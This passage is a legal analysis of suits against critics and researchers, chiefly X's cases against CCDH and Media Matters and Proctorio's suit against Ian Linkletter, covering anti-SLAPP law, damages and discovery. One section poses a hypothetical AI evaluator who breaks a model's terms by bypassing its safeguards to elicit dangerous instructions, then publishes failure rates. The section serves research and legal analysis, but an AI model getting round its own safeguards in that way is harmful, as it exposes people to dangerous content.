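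X's advertising losses were remote in this sense because they depended on CCDH writing a critical report and advertisers acting on it. The relevant date was 2019, when CCDH opened its account. Musk didn't own the company then, and nobody could have foreseen that he would buy it, readmit tens of thousands of banned users, and lose advertisers after a nonprofit wrote about them.

Hawk replied that the terms of service warned users that policies could change. According to Courthouse News, Breyer answered that this reduced foreseeability to "one of the most vapid extensions of law I've ever heard." X also argued that CCDH accepted newer terms each time it used the platform, but this did not help because the version in force when the report came out dated from June 2022, before Musk's purchase.

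The First Amendment ground is broader. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a public figure cannot avoid the strict requirements of defamation law by bringing a different legal claim over a publication. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several mid-Atlantic states, applied this rule in *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999). Journalists had gone undercover to film how a supermarket chain's stores handled food, and the chain tried to recover the sales it lost after the broadcast. The court refused because customers had reacted to the content of the broadcast.

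There are exceptions, and X relied on them. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a source sue newspapers for breaking a promise of confidentiality after they printed his name and he lost his job. But there, publishing the name was the breach. In a later Ninth Circuit case, activists used deception to get into Planned Parenthood events and secretly record people. The court upheld damages for the cost of protecting staff and preventing further infiltration, because the organisation would probably have spent that money even if the activists had never released a video.

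Breyer read these cases as distinguishing harm caused by the breach from harm caused by other people's reactions to the publication. X had claimed only the second kind. It argued that lost advertising is a concrete economic loss, unlike a vague injury to reputation. Food Lion could presumably have measured its lost sales too, and Breyer answered that the constitutional question is what caused the loss, not whether it can be measured.

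### The cost of investigating

At the hearing in February 2024, X offered a different theory of damages. Hawk said X's staff had spent dozens of hours, perhaps more than a hundred, working out what CCDH had taken and how. He said X had also spent tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps more than a hundred thousand, on measures against scraping, and he mentioned the load on its servers.

Breyer accepted that these costs didn't raise the same constitutional problem, since they came from X's response to the scraping, but he still refused to let X add them to its complaint. He reasoned that CCDH couldn't have foreseen them in 2019 because its scraping gave X nothing to investigate. The group had collected tweets that anyone could read, in a quantity too small to burden the servers, and its report had named the tool, the accounts and the number of tweets. He thought that if X really had spent the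 money, it did so to prevent unflattering conclusions about the platform. He called that entirely reasonable for a business, but not something CCDH should have anticipated.

He also rejected the idea that a company may spend any amount to prevent a repeat of any breach and then recover the cost from the user. If it could, he wrote in a footnote, no plaintiff would ever have to show foreseeable damage.

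### The Brandwatch claims

The CFAA claim concerned the borrowed login, not the scraping. A private plaintiff can sue under the CFAA only if it suffered a qualifying loss, which the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) must relate to technological harm, such as corrupted files. X claimed at least $5,000 in costs in one year, listing its internal investigation and lawyers' fees. But CCDH had not changed or deleted anything, and according to the complaint, the data was on Brandwatch's servers. Breyer dismissed the claim for lack of loss and did not decide whether using someone else's login was unauthorised access.

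The two claims about X's contract with Brandwatch also failed because X had to show that CCDH caused Brandwatch to break the contract. By X's own account, Brandwatch didn't know that CCDH was using its service, so CCDH hadn't persuaded it to do anything. Any failure by Brandwatch to secure the data came before CCDH's access and made it possible. X also sought damages for the same lost advertising under these claims, and the First Amendment again barred them.

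### What Breyer said of X's motive

Breyer wrote in the first paragraph of his ruling, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." He thought X might also hope to deter other critics, and cited a survey of 167 researchers in which more than 100 studies of X had been cancelled, stalled or redirected. Over half of those interviewed mentioned fearing that X would sue them. The survey can't show how much of that fear came from this lawsuit, and X also restricted researchers' access to its data in the same period.

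X's motive mattered when Breyer refused to let it amend its complaint. Judges normally allow amendments, but can refuse one that would be futile or is meant to cause delay. Breyer found X's new damages theory futile and suspected that X wanted to make CCDH spend more on its defence. The motive didn't decide whether X's claims were good, and he said that big companies may sue small nonprofits if the suit is otherwise sound.

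Axios' *X's lawsuit against hate speech watchdog group tossed by judge* (2024) credits the dismissal to the anti-SLAPP law. Breyer applied the same test to all four claims, which suggests that the three state claims would also have failed on an ordinary motion to dismiss. The statute's main practical benefit was financial. CCDH asked for $300,000 in legal fees, and in May 2024 the judge approved a settlement of that request, according to Law360's *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*. If CCDH's request was close to what it spent, an early and complete victory cost more than four times the Midas Project's annual income.

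### The case for X

A contract still binds someone who dislikes the other party. If critics could break any promise by saying that the breach helped with a report, companies couldn't safely give researchers conditional access, and hospitals or charities couldn't rely on confidentiality agreements with visitors. *Cohen* supports X here, because the Supreme Court held the press to an ordinary promise. X built its appeal on this point. In its opening brief in July 2024, X called the dispute a "garden-variety contract- and tort-law case" and said Breyer had turned it into one about free speech, as MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers* reported. In its reply that November, quoted by MLex (2024), X called its claims "vanilla" and said he had dismissed them because X failed to prove a defamation case it never brought.

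Platforms also have good reasons to restrict scraping. A scraper may keep a copy of a post that a user has deleted. Some scrapers collect private details, or send so many requests that the site slows down. LinkedIn has said it blocks about 95 million automated attempts to collect data every day. A company can't easily tell in advance which attempts come from a charity.

These arguments explain why X may ban scraping. They do less to justify the damages it wanted, because advertisers didn't leave over a privacy breach. The data came from ten people with a combined 2.5 billion views, who were not posting in confidence. X had a stronger case about Brandwatch. CCDH allegedly used another organisation's password for a service with paying customers and contractual limits, and Breyer never approved of that. He held only that X had shown neither the right kind of loss nor that CCDH had caused a breach.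 Brandwatch might have had a better claim, but it didn't sue.

The EFF (2024), a digital rights group, joined the ACLU and Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in asking the appeals court to go further than Breyer. They argue that California public policy makes a ban on scraping void when a company uses it against research in the public interest. Such a ruling would protect researchers regardless of the damages a company claimed. But judges would have to decide whose research serves the public, and companies could reasonably object that they couldn't know which of their terms were enforceable.

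X also lost a suit against Bright Data, a commercial scraper, in May 2024, partly because of copyright law, as Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) reported. X's users own their posts and only license them to X, so it can't use a contract claim to get the control over copying that a copyright owner would have.

### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit heard X's appeal on September 30, 2026. In early December, the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* still listed it as awaiting a decision. The judges seemed sceptical of X, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned X's theory of contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information.

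Melda Gurakar, a legal intern who co-wrote the EFF's analysis of Breyer's decision, said it set a precedent protecting critics. For now, other judges can follow it but don't have to, because it is a trial judge's ruling. If the Ninth Circuit affirms in a published opinion on First Amendment grounds, federal trial courts in the western states will have to follow that opinion. If it affirms only because CCDH couldn't have foreseen in 2019 the changes Musk would make, the decision will help few other critics.

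CCDH has been in court for more than three years over a suit it won at the first opportunity. An anti-SLAPP victory doesn't stop a wealthy plaintiff from appealing, because any losing party can appeal a ruling that ends the whole case.

### Gopher Media v. Melone

For more than two decades, under *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit let defendants who lost an anti-SLAPP motion in federal court appeal immediately. The court ended that right in October 2025, when a larger group of its judges, sitting en banc with the power to overturn its earlier decisions, overruled *Batzel* in *Gopher Media v. Melone*.

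Federal appeals courts normally hear an appeal only after the case is over. In *Batzel*, the court had relied on an exception, the collateral order doctrine, which covers a few rulings that settle an important question completely separate from the merits and that a court couldn't effectively review later. A ruling on an anti-SLAPP motion doesn't fit this exception well, because at the second step the judge asks how likely the plaintiff is to win, which is a question about the merits.

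The change also had practical reasons. A defendant with a weak anti-SLAPP motion could appeal its denial and delay a valid claim for a year or more, leaving an injured plaintiff to wait while the appeals court considered a case with hardly any evidence in it. Gopher Media also brought these denials into line with most other refusals to dismiss, which defendants can't appeal immediately either.

But the statute is meant to spare defendants the litigation itself, and an appeal after trial can't undo it. If Breyer had denied CCDH's motion under today's rule, the group would have had to hand over its emails and research files, answer questions under oath and perhaps go through a trial before an appeals court reviewed his decision. It might eventually have won and recovered some fees, but a small nonprofit could run out of money first, or settle by withdrawing a report it believed to be accurate.

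A defendant in federal court can ask the trial judge to certify a question for early appeal, but both that judge and the appeals court must agree. In California's state courts, the anti-SLAPP statute still gives defendants an immediate right to appeal if their motion is denied. A company that can choose where to sue therefore has a reason to prefer federal court.

The Ninth Circuit later ruled similarly in *California v. Meta* (August 2026), holding that Meta couldn't immediately appeal a refusal to dismiss under Section 230, which protects online services from many claims over what their users post. Sophia Cope (2026), writing for the EFF in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objected that the ruling would make it harder for small services as well as large ones to end such suits early. A volunteer-run forum, unlike Meta, probably can't afford years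 of litigation over the same kind of claim.

### An AI evaluator who breaks a model's terms

Suppose an evaluator opens an account with an AI company whose terms forbid trying to bypass the model's safeguards. She bypasses them anyway, gets the model to explain how to make something dangerous, and publishes how often it did so. Several business customers cancel their contracts, and the company sues her in California for breach of the terms, seeking the lost revenue.

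Breyer's First Amendment reasoning would protect the evaluator well against this claim. The customers reacted to her report, so the company would have to sue for defamation and show that the report was false. The foreseeability argument would help her less. CCDH joined Twitter years before the events it wrote about, but an evaluator who signs up to expose failures can probably foresee that customers may leave if she finds any. The company could also show that she accepted its latest terms the week before the test, whereas X made no such allegation about CCDH.

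A careful company would therefore sue only for breach and leave the lost customers out of its damages claim. It would ask for the cost of its engineers' time spent tracing her prompts, checking whether anyone else had used the same method and repairing the safeguard. Breyer said such costs raised no similar constitutional problem, and they resemble the security spending that Planned Parenthood recovered.

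She could still say that they were unforeseeable or unnecessary, but her position would be harder than CCDH's. Breyer thought X had nothing to investigate because CCDH had read public tweets and fully described its method. An evaluator who breaks a safeguard has found a real weakness, which a responsible company would want to investigate. She may also have left the exact prompts out of her report to avoid helping criminals, so the company would still have something to find out. She could weaken the claim by sending the company the prompts privately before publishing. She could also make few queries and pay for them, so that the company couldn't charge her for computing time as well.

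The company could point out that it would have had to fix the weakness whoever found it, but that would also undermine its claim for the repair cost, because the evaluator's breach only made it pay sooner. A judge might agree and let the company recover only the cost of the few hours it spent investigating her account. No court has yet decided this for an AI evaluator.

She could probably still pass the first anti-SLAPP step, because Breyer treated gathering data for publication as protected separately from the reports. Someone who tested the model out of curiosity and only later decided to publish would be less certain to pass. The second step might depend on whether the engineers really worked the hours claimed and whether those hours were reasonable. Because that is a factual dispute, a federal judge would probably allow discovery before ruling. In the Planned Parenthood litigation, the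 trial judge declined to separate permissible from impermissible damages on a motion to dismiss because there were too many kinds of damages. A company that claimed both response costs and lost sales could hope for the same result.

An AI company's CFAA claim would also be somewhat stronger than X's, because its model runs on servers it owns or rents, while X complained about access to Brandwatch's. X had cited a case in which a magistrate judge counted Facebook's efforts to investigate and stop a user as a loss. Breyer distinguished that case because Facebook had disabled the man's accounts and blocked his access, which X couldn't do at Brandwatch. An AI company can do both. But it would still have to argue that a model's bad answer to a researcher's prompt is a technological harm, even though her test wouldn't have corrupted the model or interrupted the service for anyone else.

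If the judge denied her motion, *Gopher Media* would prevent an immediate appeal, and the company could then demand her drafts, test logs and correspondence with other researchers. The company might be suing over $20,000 in staff time, far less than the cost of defending the case. It would have little to gain financially, but it could offer to drop the suit if she took down the report and promised not to test its models again.

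## X Corp. v. Media Matters: a similar suit that went on to discovery

X lost its suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in San Francisco before discovery began. In November 2023, while that suit was still pending, X sued Media Matters in Fort Worth, Texas, over another report that had alarmed advertisers. By the summer of 2026 the two sides were still fighting over documents, and no judge or jury had decided whether the report was misleading.

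### The report and the screenshots

Eric Hananoki's Media Matters article *As Musk endorses antisemitic conspiracy theory, X has been placing ads* (2023) included screenshots of ads for Apple, Bravo, IBM, Oracle and Xfinity next to posts praising Hitler and the Nazi Party. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, had claimed that X protected brands from appearing beside toxic posts, and Hananoki offered the screenshots as proof that it didn't. He wrote that Media Matters had "recently found" the ads but didn't explain how it had looked for them.

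X Corp.'s *Complaint* (2023) uses X's internal data to reconstruct the method. It alleges that Media Matters used an account more than 30 days old, which avoided an ad filter that X applies to new users. The account followed only 30 others, all extremists or large brands, while a typical active user follows 219. When this failed to produce the pairings, Media Matters allegedly scrolled and refreshed until it had loaded 13 to 15 times as many ads per hour as an ordinary user sees. According to the complaint, it then cropped the surrounding posts out of the screenshots and kept the account private, so readers couldn't see whom the account followed.

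X calculated that the pairings accounted for about one in every 110 million impressions it served that day. It said that only Media Matters had seen the IBM, Comcast and Oracle ads beside the posts in the report.

X calls the images "manufactured", but it accepts that its own system put those ads next to those posts. The dispute is about what the report implied. If Hananoki meant only that X couldn't guarantee what Yaccarino had promised, a few examples were enough, however hard the researchers had to work to get them. But the screenshots were no evidence that ordinary users often saw such pairings, and readers could easily take him to mean that because the report didn't explain how the researchers got them.

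X's own figures are also less decisive than they look, because X counted only people who saw ads beside the posts Hananoki cited, not beside other extremist posts. Its complaint also says that 99% of the ad placements it measured in 2023 met an industry safety standard, which is much less reassuring. The other 1% may not have been near Nazi content, but it would be a lot of ads on a platform with 500 million users. And most people on X have probably had their accounts for more than thirty days, so using an account that old made the test more typical.

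On the day X sued, Shellenberger and Gutentag (2023) wrote in *Democrats’ Need To Censor And Spread Disinformation Behind Media War* that they could not replicate the finding. Without a published method, their failure doesn't show much, because they may have run a different test.

### How to document a test

AI evaluators face the same objection. A tester who gets a chatbot to praise Hitler after a thousand attempts has found a real failure, but the company can fairly answer that almost no customer will ever see it. The details X accused Media Matters of omitting are a useful guide to what a tester should record.

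| What X says the report left out | What an AI evaluator could publish |
|---|---|
| The age and privacy settings of the account | The model version, the dates, the type of account and its settings |
| The 30 accounts it followed | Any instructions, earlier messages or documents the model received before the question |
| The scrolling and refreshing | The number of attempts and the number that failed |
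| The posts above and below each pairing | Full transcripts of the examples in the report |
| The rarity of the pairings | Results from ordinary prompts, or a plain statement that the test doesn't measure how often users meet the problem |

This information is most useful in the report itself, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss can usually read the publication that the complaint attacks, but not the defendant's private files. If Hananoki had written that his group built an account to find out whether the pairings were possible, X could hardly have alleged that he hid it. X could still have argued that the headline overstated the result, since the headline is what many readers, and perhaps some advertisers, remember.

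### The claims X chose

X brought three claims under Texas law, including business disparagement. That claim requires a company to show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement about its business, with malice and without a legal privilege, and that the statement caused a specific financial loss. Defamation law protects reputation more generally, and courts sometimes presume the harm. X gave up little by choosing disparagement, the narrower claim, because it could name the advertisers that had left.

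The claim for interference with contract requires an existing contract, deliberate interference and a resulting loss. X's third claim, interference with prospective economic advantage, concerns deals it would probably have made. In Texas, the plaintiff must also show that the defendant did something independently unlawful, and X pointed to the alleged disparagement as that unlawful act.

X alleged that Media Matters had knowingly published a falsehood, so it could recover lost advertising revenue if it proved its case. In its suit against CCDH, X had avoided arguing that the reports were false, and the First Amendment blocked it from recovering such losses. X also asked the court to order the Media Matters article taken down, Courthouse News reported.

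Media Matters moved to dismiss, arguing that X hadn't alleged that any advertiser was obliged to keep buying ads, and that past purchases aren't a contract for future ones (MediaPost's *Media Matters Seeks Dismissal Of X's Suit Over Critical Report*). X answered that the group had run an "ideologically driven campaign" to destroy its business relationships (MediaPost's *Musk Battles Media Matters Over Brand Safety Report*).

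Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case on August 29, 2024. According to the extracts in Libertarian Guide's *X's Lawsuit Against Media Matters Can Go Forward*, he applied the usual rule that a judge must accept the facts in the complaint as true at this stage. Techdirt's *Elon Musk's Ridiculous SLAPP Suit Gets Green Light from Partisan Judge* (2024) argued that Musk had in effect already won, whatever the eventual outcome. That criticism is fair about the cost of waiting for proof, since X's allegations were still unproven, but it gives too little credit to the complaint, which was unusually detailed about the method Media Matters allegedly used.

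X may have most trouble proving that the report caused its losses. The evening before it appeared, Musk had endorsed a conspiracy theory that Jews were bringing minorities into the country to replace white people. IBM's statement helps X, because IBM said it was suspending its ads while it investigated an "entirely unacceptable situation". But Lionsgate, Paramount, Sony and Warner Bros. Discovery also left, and the report hadn't mentioned them. X blames the report for their departures too, but Musk's post is an obvious alternative explanation. Media Matters (2024) adds that the press had been covering ads beside hate speech on X for more than a year.

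### Why the Texas anti-SLAPP law didn't help

Texas has a strong anti-SLAPP statute, the Texas Citizens Participation Act. In a Texas state court, Media Matters could have filed a motion that would have paused most discovery. X would then have needed "clear and specific evidence" for every part of its claims, and Media Matters could have appealed at once if it lost. X might have survived the motion, since it had its own records of the test account. It would have had more trouble showing malice, because the evidence of what Hananoki knew was in Media Matters' files.

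X sued in federal court instead, where the Fifth Circuit had already held in *Klocke v. Watson* (2019) that Texas's anti-SLAPP law does not apply. Thomas Klocke, a student in Texas, killed himself after his university punished him over another student's accusation of harassment. His father sued the accuser for defamation. The trial judge dismissed the case under the anti-SLAPP law, but the Fifth Circuit reversed the dismissal.

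When federal courts hear claims under state law, they apply the state's substantive law but follow federal procedure. A state rule gives way if it conflicts with a federal rule on the same question. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure set out when a judge may end a case before trial. Under Rule 12, the judge considers whether the complaint would succeed if its facts were true, and under Rule 56, whether the evidence leaves anything for a jury to decide. The Texas statute makes the plaintiff produce evidence at the start, which neither rule requires, so the Fifth Circuit held that it could not apply in federal court.

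Four other federal appeals courts reached similar results between 2015 and 2020. The D.C. Circuit refused to apply the District of Columbia's anti-SLAPP statute in *Abbas v. Foreign Policy Group*, the Eleventh Circuit refused to apply Georgia's in *Carbone v. CNN*, and the Second Circuit refused to apply California's in *La Liberte v. Reid*. In *Los Lobos Renewable Power v. Americulture*, the Tenth Circuit held that New Mexico's statute was purely procedural and so did not apply in federal court.

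The First Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Godin v. Schencks* (2010). It held that Maine's statute could operate alongside the Federal Rules because it addresses a separate issue, whether a lawsuit aimed at someone's petitioning activity should go ahead. The court also worried that plaintiffs would otherwise sue in federal court just to escape the statute. The Ninth Circuit has applied California's law since 1999, in the reduced form that CCDH used. Judge Alex Kozinski argued in 2013 that his court was wrong to do so.

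The courts that reject these statutes have the stronger technical argument, at least for laws like Texas's that require evidence before discovery. But the First Circuit's worry was justified. X could avoid the Texas law by filing in a federal court in Texas, and a defendant can't move a case from federal to state court. Media Matters would have been no better off in a federal court in Washington, its home city, because of *Abbas*.

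Discovery therefore began before O'Connor ruled on the motion to dismiss. X was already asking him in May 2024 to compel Media Matters to produce documents.

### The donor records

X had asked Media Matters to identify every donor, with their addresses and the time, place and amount of each gift. It also asked for documents on the group's fundraising and its funding for work about X or Musk, and for its messages with donors about either.

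O'Connor recognised that the First Amendment might protect some of this. He postponed the question and gave Media Matters until June 14, 2024 to search for the documents and list the ones it considered privileged. Such a list, called a privilege log, lets a judge assess the claim without the other side reading the documents.

Media Matters didn't search separately for the donor list or the fundraising documents, saying those requests overlapped with others. On September 27, O'Connor ruled that the group had forfeited any privilege by ignoring his order and told it to produce everything.

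The appeals court suspended that order on October 20. Three Fifth Circuit judges, in *X Corp. v. Media Matters for America* (2024), called the group's defiance "puzzling" and thought O'Connor had reasonably concluded that it never intended to make the list. They still ruled for Media Matters because the demand was out of proportion to the case. X said the records would show how Media Matters had funded its conduct and whether it had profited. The judges doubted that this required the name of every donor, and saw no use for home addresses.

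The judges also took Musk's threats seriously. He had said that X would pursue "anyone funding that organization". O'Connor had declined to issue a protective order that both sides had agreed to, telling them they could sign a private contract instead, but the court can punish violations only if it has issued an order. The judges did accept that some messages with donors could be relevant.

This ruling protects watchdogs less than it seems to, because the judges relied on Rule 26, the ordinary limit on discovery, and left open whether the First Amendment restricts a private company's demand for donors' names as it restricts a state's. The Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Media Matters* (2024) asked the court to recognise a First Amendment privilege, or at least to apply Rule 26 strictly where free speech is at stake. At the hearing in February 2025, judges worried that disclosure could chill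 speech and asked how donors' names could prove that an article was false, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Questions X's Need For Watchdog's Donor Lists*.

The appeal is undecided and has been on hold since July 2025 while the courts settle where the case belongs, so only a temporary order protects the donors' names, and a later panel could overturn it. A watchdog in this position should list the documents it is withholding, even if the list seems pointless, because Media Matters nearly lost its donors' privacy by not making one.

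### Discovery in both directions

Media Matters also wanted documents, especially about Musk's role in deciding what stays on X. X accused it of looking for a "scoop" in Musk's personal messages, and in May 2025 argued that he shouldn't have to testify because he had no specific knowledge of the case and was "one of the busiest men on the planet" (Law360's *X Corp. v Media Matters for America et al*). Courts often protect top executives from questioning about matters their subordinates know better, but the argument is weaker here because Musk owned X and had personally threatened Media Matters with a "thermonuclear lawsuit".

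The same Law360 page reports that O'Connor bought and sold shares in Tesla, Musk's car company, in the year X sued. Tesla is not a party to the case.

On April 23, 2026, O'Connor ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). X had been asking for the names for at least a year and had complained of "boilerplate objections". The order for editorial information is consistent with *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), in which the Supreme Court refused to give journalists a First Amendment privilege for their editorial decisions when a plaintiff has to prove what they knew. The order for employee lists is harder to justify, though X could argue that it needs them to identify witnesses. Staff who were not involved in the report may reasonably dislike having their names given to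 a company whose owner has threatened their employer.

On July 23, the court ordered X to give Media Matters formerly public posts that X had deleted, but not those that users chose to delete, according to Mealey's *Motions To Compel Partially Granted In X Corp. Ad Dispute* (2026). The posts X deleted could help show how much extremist material was on the platform, and so whether the screenshots were as unrepresentative as X says.

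### The fight over where to hold the trial

MPR News (2025) reported that X's choice of Fort Worth was controversial because neither side was based there. X was a Nevada corporation headquartered in San Francisco, but it argued that it had offices and millions of users in Texas and that the report had targeted advertisers doing business there. In January 2025 X listed the advertisers it said the report had affected, and according to Media Matters none was based in Texas. Oracle, then headquartered in Austin, was the only company in the report that had kept its ads on X.

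That March, Media Matters asked O'Connor to move the case to San Francisco, noting that X's terms of service sent disputes to the courts there. Such terms can help a critic as well as the company, but Media Matters had waited more than a year to invoke them. O'Connor refused in May, citing the delay and "gamesmanship", and asked X for a brief on whether Media Matters should be punished.

Media Matters then sought mandamus, an order from an appeals court to a trial judge that is reserved for extraordinary cases, and won in July 2025. *In re Media Matters for America* (Graves, 2025) held that O'Connor could not refuse a transfer on timing alone. He had to weigh eight factors, including access to evidence, the convenience of witnesses, how crowded each court was and the local interest in the dispute. Delay could count against Media Matters, but only as part of that assessment.

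The ruling didn't order a transfer, and O'Connor refused one again in September (Koenig, 2025, *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit*). JD Journal's *Judge Rules Musk’s X Can Proceed with Defamation Lawsuit Against Media Matters* lists his reasons as X's presence in Texas and its updated terms, which now send some disputes to Texas courts. X moved its headquarters to Texas after suing.

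On August 21, 2026, the Fifth Circuit replaced its 2025 opinion with a nearly identical one. The earlier opinion had cancelled O'Connor's May 2025 order directly. In the new one, *In re Media Matters for America*, Graves (2026) told O'Connor to cancel the order and analyse the question afresh. Graves didn't mention the September refusal, so it is unclear whether O'Connor has already done what the court wants. Nearly three years into the case, a move to California could reopen the anti-SLAPP question, but a judge there would first have to decide which state's statute applied.

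### Ireland and Singapore

X's affiliates also sued in Ireland and Singapore. In March 2025 Media Matters sued X, Twitter International Unlimited Company and Twitter Asia Pacific in San Francisco. Its *Complaint* (2025) accuses them of "libel tourism", the practice of suing over a publication wherever the law suits the plaintiff best.

Ireland and Singapore are attractive to plaintiffs because neither has an equivalent of the American rule that a public figure must prove the critic knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A defendant there generally has to prove that what it published was true. The SPEECH Act, a 2010 US law, stops American courts from enforcing most foreign defamation judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards. This protects a nonprofit's assets in the US, but the nonprofit still has to pay for its defense abroad.

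The judge in San Francisco left the Texas case to O'Connor. The San Francisco judge criticised Media Matters for waiting over a year to rely on X's terms, as Eslinger (2025) reported in *Media Matters' Delay Irks Judge In X 'Libel Tourism' Case*, but still blocked the foreign suits. On December 19, 2025, the Ninth Circuit lifted that block because Media Matters had waited too long, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). The decision doesn't give companies a general right to sue American critics abroad, and a watchdog that relied on a similar clause in the first month of a suit might well succeed.

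### The advertisers' case

In August 2024 X also sued the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade group, and several of its members, alleging that they had illegally agreed to boycott the platform. The federation ran the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, whose safety standard X had cited in its complaint against Media Matters. The alliance closed within days of the suit, before any judge had considered X's claims.

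X then lost in the trial court. In late July 2026 it gave up its claims against the federation (Law360's *X, Ad Group End Fight Over Alleged Ad Boycott Scheme*), but a week later it was asking the Fifth Circuit to revive its claims against ten advertisers (MediaPost's *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers* (2026)). Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other companies opposing the appeal say X lost their business to competitors after Musk bought it (Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

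### What the case has cost

Media Matters told the courts it had spent millions of dollars on the legal fight, Bloomberg Law reported. The Texas docket makes that plausible. By May 2025, eighteen months into the case, it had 204 entries on PacerMonitor and listed thirteen lawyers for Media Matters from two firms.

Media Matters laid off about a dozen people in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Its president, Angelo Carusone, attributed the layoffs to legal attacks on several fronts and to changes in the media business. The attacks by then included investigations by two state attorneys general, so the layoffs can't all be attributed to X. The Federal Trade Commission's demand came a year later.

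CNN's *Elon Musk’s X lawsuit against Media Matters scheduled for trial in April* reported the original trial date, April 2025. The court later moved the trial to February 23, 2026. Five months after that date, O'Connor was still ruling on which documents each side had to produce, and in August the Fifth Circuit sent the question of whether the case belonged in Texas back to him.

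## Proctorio v. Linkletter and anti-SLAPP laws outside California

Proctorio, which makes exam-monitoring software, sued Ian Linkletter for sharing links in August 2020 to videos the company had made itself. X accuses Media Matters of misleading its readers, but Proctorio couldn't make that accusation about its own videos.

Linkletter was a learning technology specialist at the University of British Columbia. The university licensed Proctorio's software, which monitors students on their own computers while they take exams at home. In June 2020 he objected online to the way the company and its chief executive had handled a student's complaint. He then argued on Twitter that the software was causing students distress, and he later told the courts that he was concerned about discrimination against students with disabilities and students from racial minorities.

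To learn more about the software, he set up a test course with no students and listed himself as its instructor, which gave him access to Proctorio's Help Centre. The Help Centre linked to instructional videos that the company kept on YouTube as "unlisted", so only people with the link could find them. Over two days he tweeted links to seven of them. After Proctorio disabled the links, he posted a screenshot of one of its training pages showing that they no longer worked. The company sued on September 1, 2020. The next day a judge, without hearing from Linkletter, banned him from downloading or sharing anything from Proctorio's online platform, as the Court of Appeal for British Columbia recounted in *Linkletter v. Proctorio, Incorporated* (2023).

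### Proctorio's argument

Proctorio sought damages from Linkletter for breach of confidence, copyright infringement and bypassing a technological lock on copyrighted material. It also asked for a permanent ban on sharing its information, according to *Proctorio asserts legal claim to protect confidential and copyrighted content* (2024) by Fasken, the law firm that represented the company on appeal.

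Proctorio said it was trying to keep students from seeing material meant for instructors. A student who knows how the software looks for cheating may be able to evade it, and a competitor may be able to copy it. Linkletter also had access only because of his job at the university. Cassels, the firm that represented Proctorio at the first hearing, stresses in *Supreme Court of British Columbia Dismisses First Anti-SLAPP Motion* (2022) that the company wasn't trying to stop him or anyone else from criticising its software. Proctorio's position was stronger than X's against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), whose researchers had copied tweets that anyone could read.

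### The test in British Columbia

Linkletter asked the court to dismiss the suit under the province's Protection of Public Participation Act (2019). Under the Act, a defendant must first show that the suit arises from their expression on a matter of public interest. The judge must then dismiss the suit unless the plaintiff meets two conditions.

The plaintiff must show grounds to believe that its claim has substantial merit and that the defendant has no valid defence. This standard is fairly low, because the claim needs only a real prospect of success and the judge doesn't decide who will probably win. The plaintiff must also show that the harm it suffered from the expression is serious enough that the public interest in letting the suit continue outweighs the public interest in protecting the expression.

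California's statute has no equivalent of the weighing exercise, so a plaintiff who will probably win can continue the suit however little harm the speech did. A judge in British Columbia can dismiss a legally sound claim if the harm to public debate outweighs the reasons for letting it continue. According to BLG's *SLAPP-back* (2023), a defendant who gets a suit dismissed under the Act should normally recover everything spent on the defence.

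### Why Linkletter lost

Linkletter passed the first step easily. Proctorio argued that it was suing over the disclosure of its information, not his opinions, but the judge found that he had posted the links to support his criticism.

On breach of confidence, Linkletter's lawyers showed that most of the videos' content was already public, for instance in a demonstration on the publisher McGraw Hill's website. The judge answered that this material was scattered across many sources, and that the links themselves were secret, like an unlisted phone number. The evidence conflicted on whether Linkletter had accepted Proctorio's terms of service before he saw the videos. That helped the company at this stage, because it needed only grounds to believe that he had. His tweets also hurt his case, because he had encouraged others to sign on as instructors using "a computer you can torch".

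On copyright, Linkletter argued that a link only tells people where something is. The Supreme Court of Canada had accepted a similar argument in a defamation case, *Crookes v. Newton* (2011). The judge thought copyright was different because giving people access without the owner's permission can itself be infringement. The appeal court called the question novel and left it for trial. Linkletter also relied on fair dealing, the Canadian counterpart of fair use, but the judge thought his criticism would have been just as effective without the videos.

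The judge did dismiss the claim about the technological lock and the copyright claim over the screenshot, and he narrowed the ban on sharing to match the remaining claims.

Harm was the weakest part of Proctorio's case. The company had no concrete evidence that any student had cheated or any competitor had benefited, and Linkletter pointed out that it had kept growing after his tweets. The judge called both dangers theoretical. He found only that Linkletter had damaged the barrier between material meant for instructors and material meant for everyone else, and that the harm might have been greater without the early court order.

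But the judge also gave little weight to protecting Linkletter's expression, because he considered only the sharing of the seven links. If he had weighed Linkletter's whole campaign against the software, such slight harm would hardly have outweighed it. The narrower approach makes sense because the suit attacked only the links, and Linkletter kept criticising the company throughout. However, it lets a judge decide, with hindsight, how much proof a critic needed to show. The appeal court called the application particularly challenging and saw little weight on either side, but in April 2023 it deferred to the judge's assessment.

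In *Stand Against Proctorio's SLAPP* (2023), Linkletter told his supporters that the Act "hasn't done its job" and warned that scholars would be less willing to share what they know. On January 11, 2024, the Supreme Court of Canada (2024) refused to hear his case and ordered him to pay costs. His attempt to end the suit early had taken more than three years, and Fasken wrote later in 2024 that the suit was "now proceeding". Linkletter had raised money from the public for his defence and promised to donate it to a civil liberties group if a court made Proctorio cover all his costs.

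### Documents and opinions

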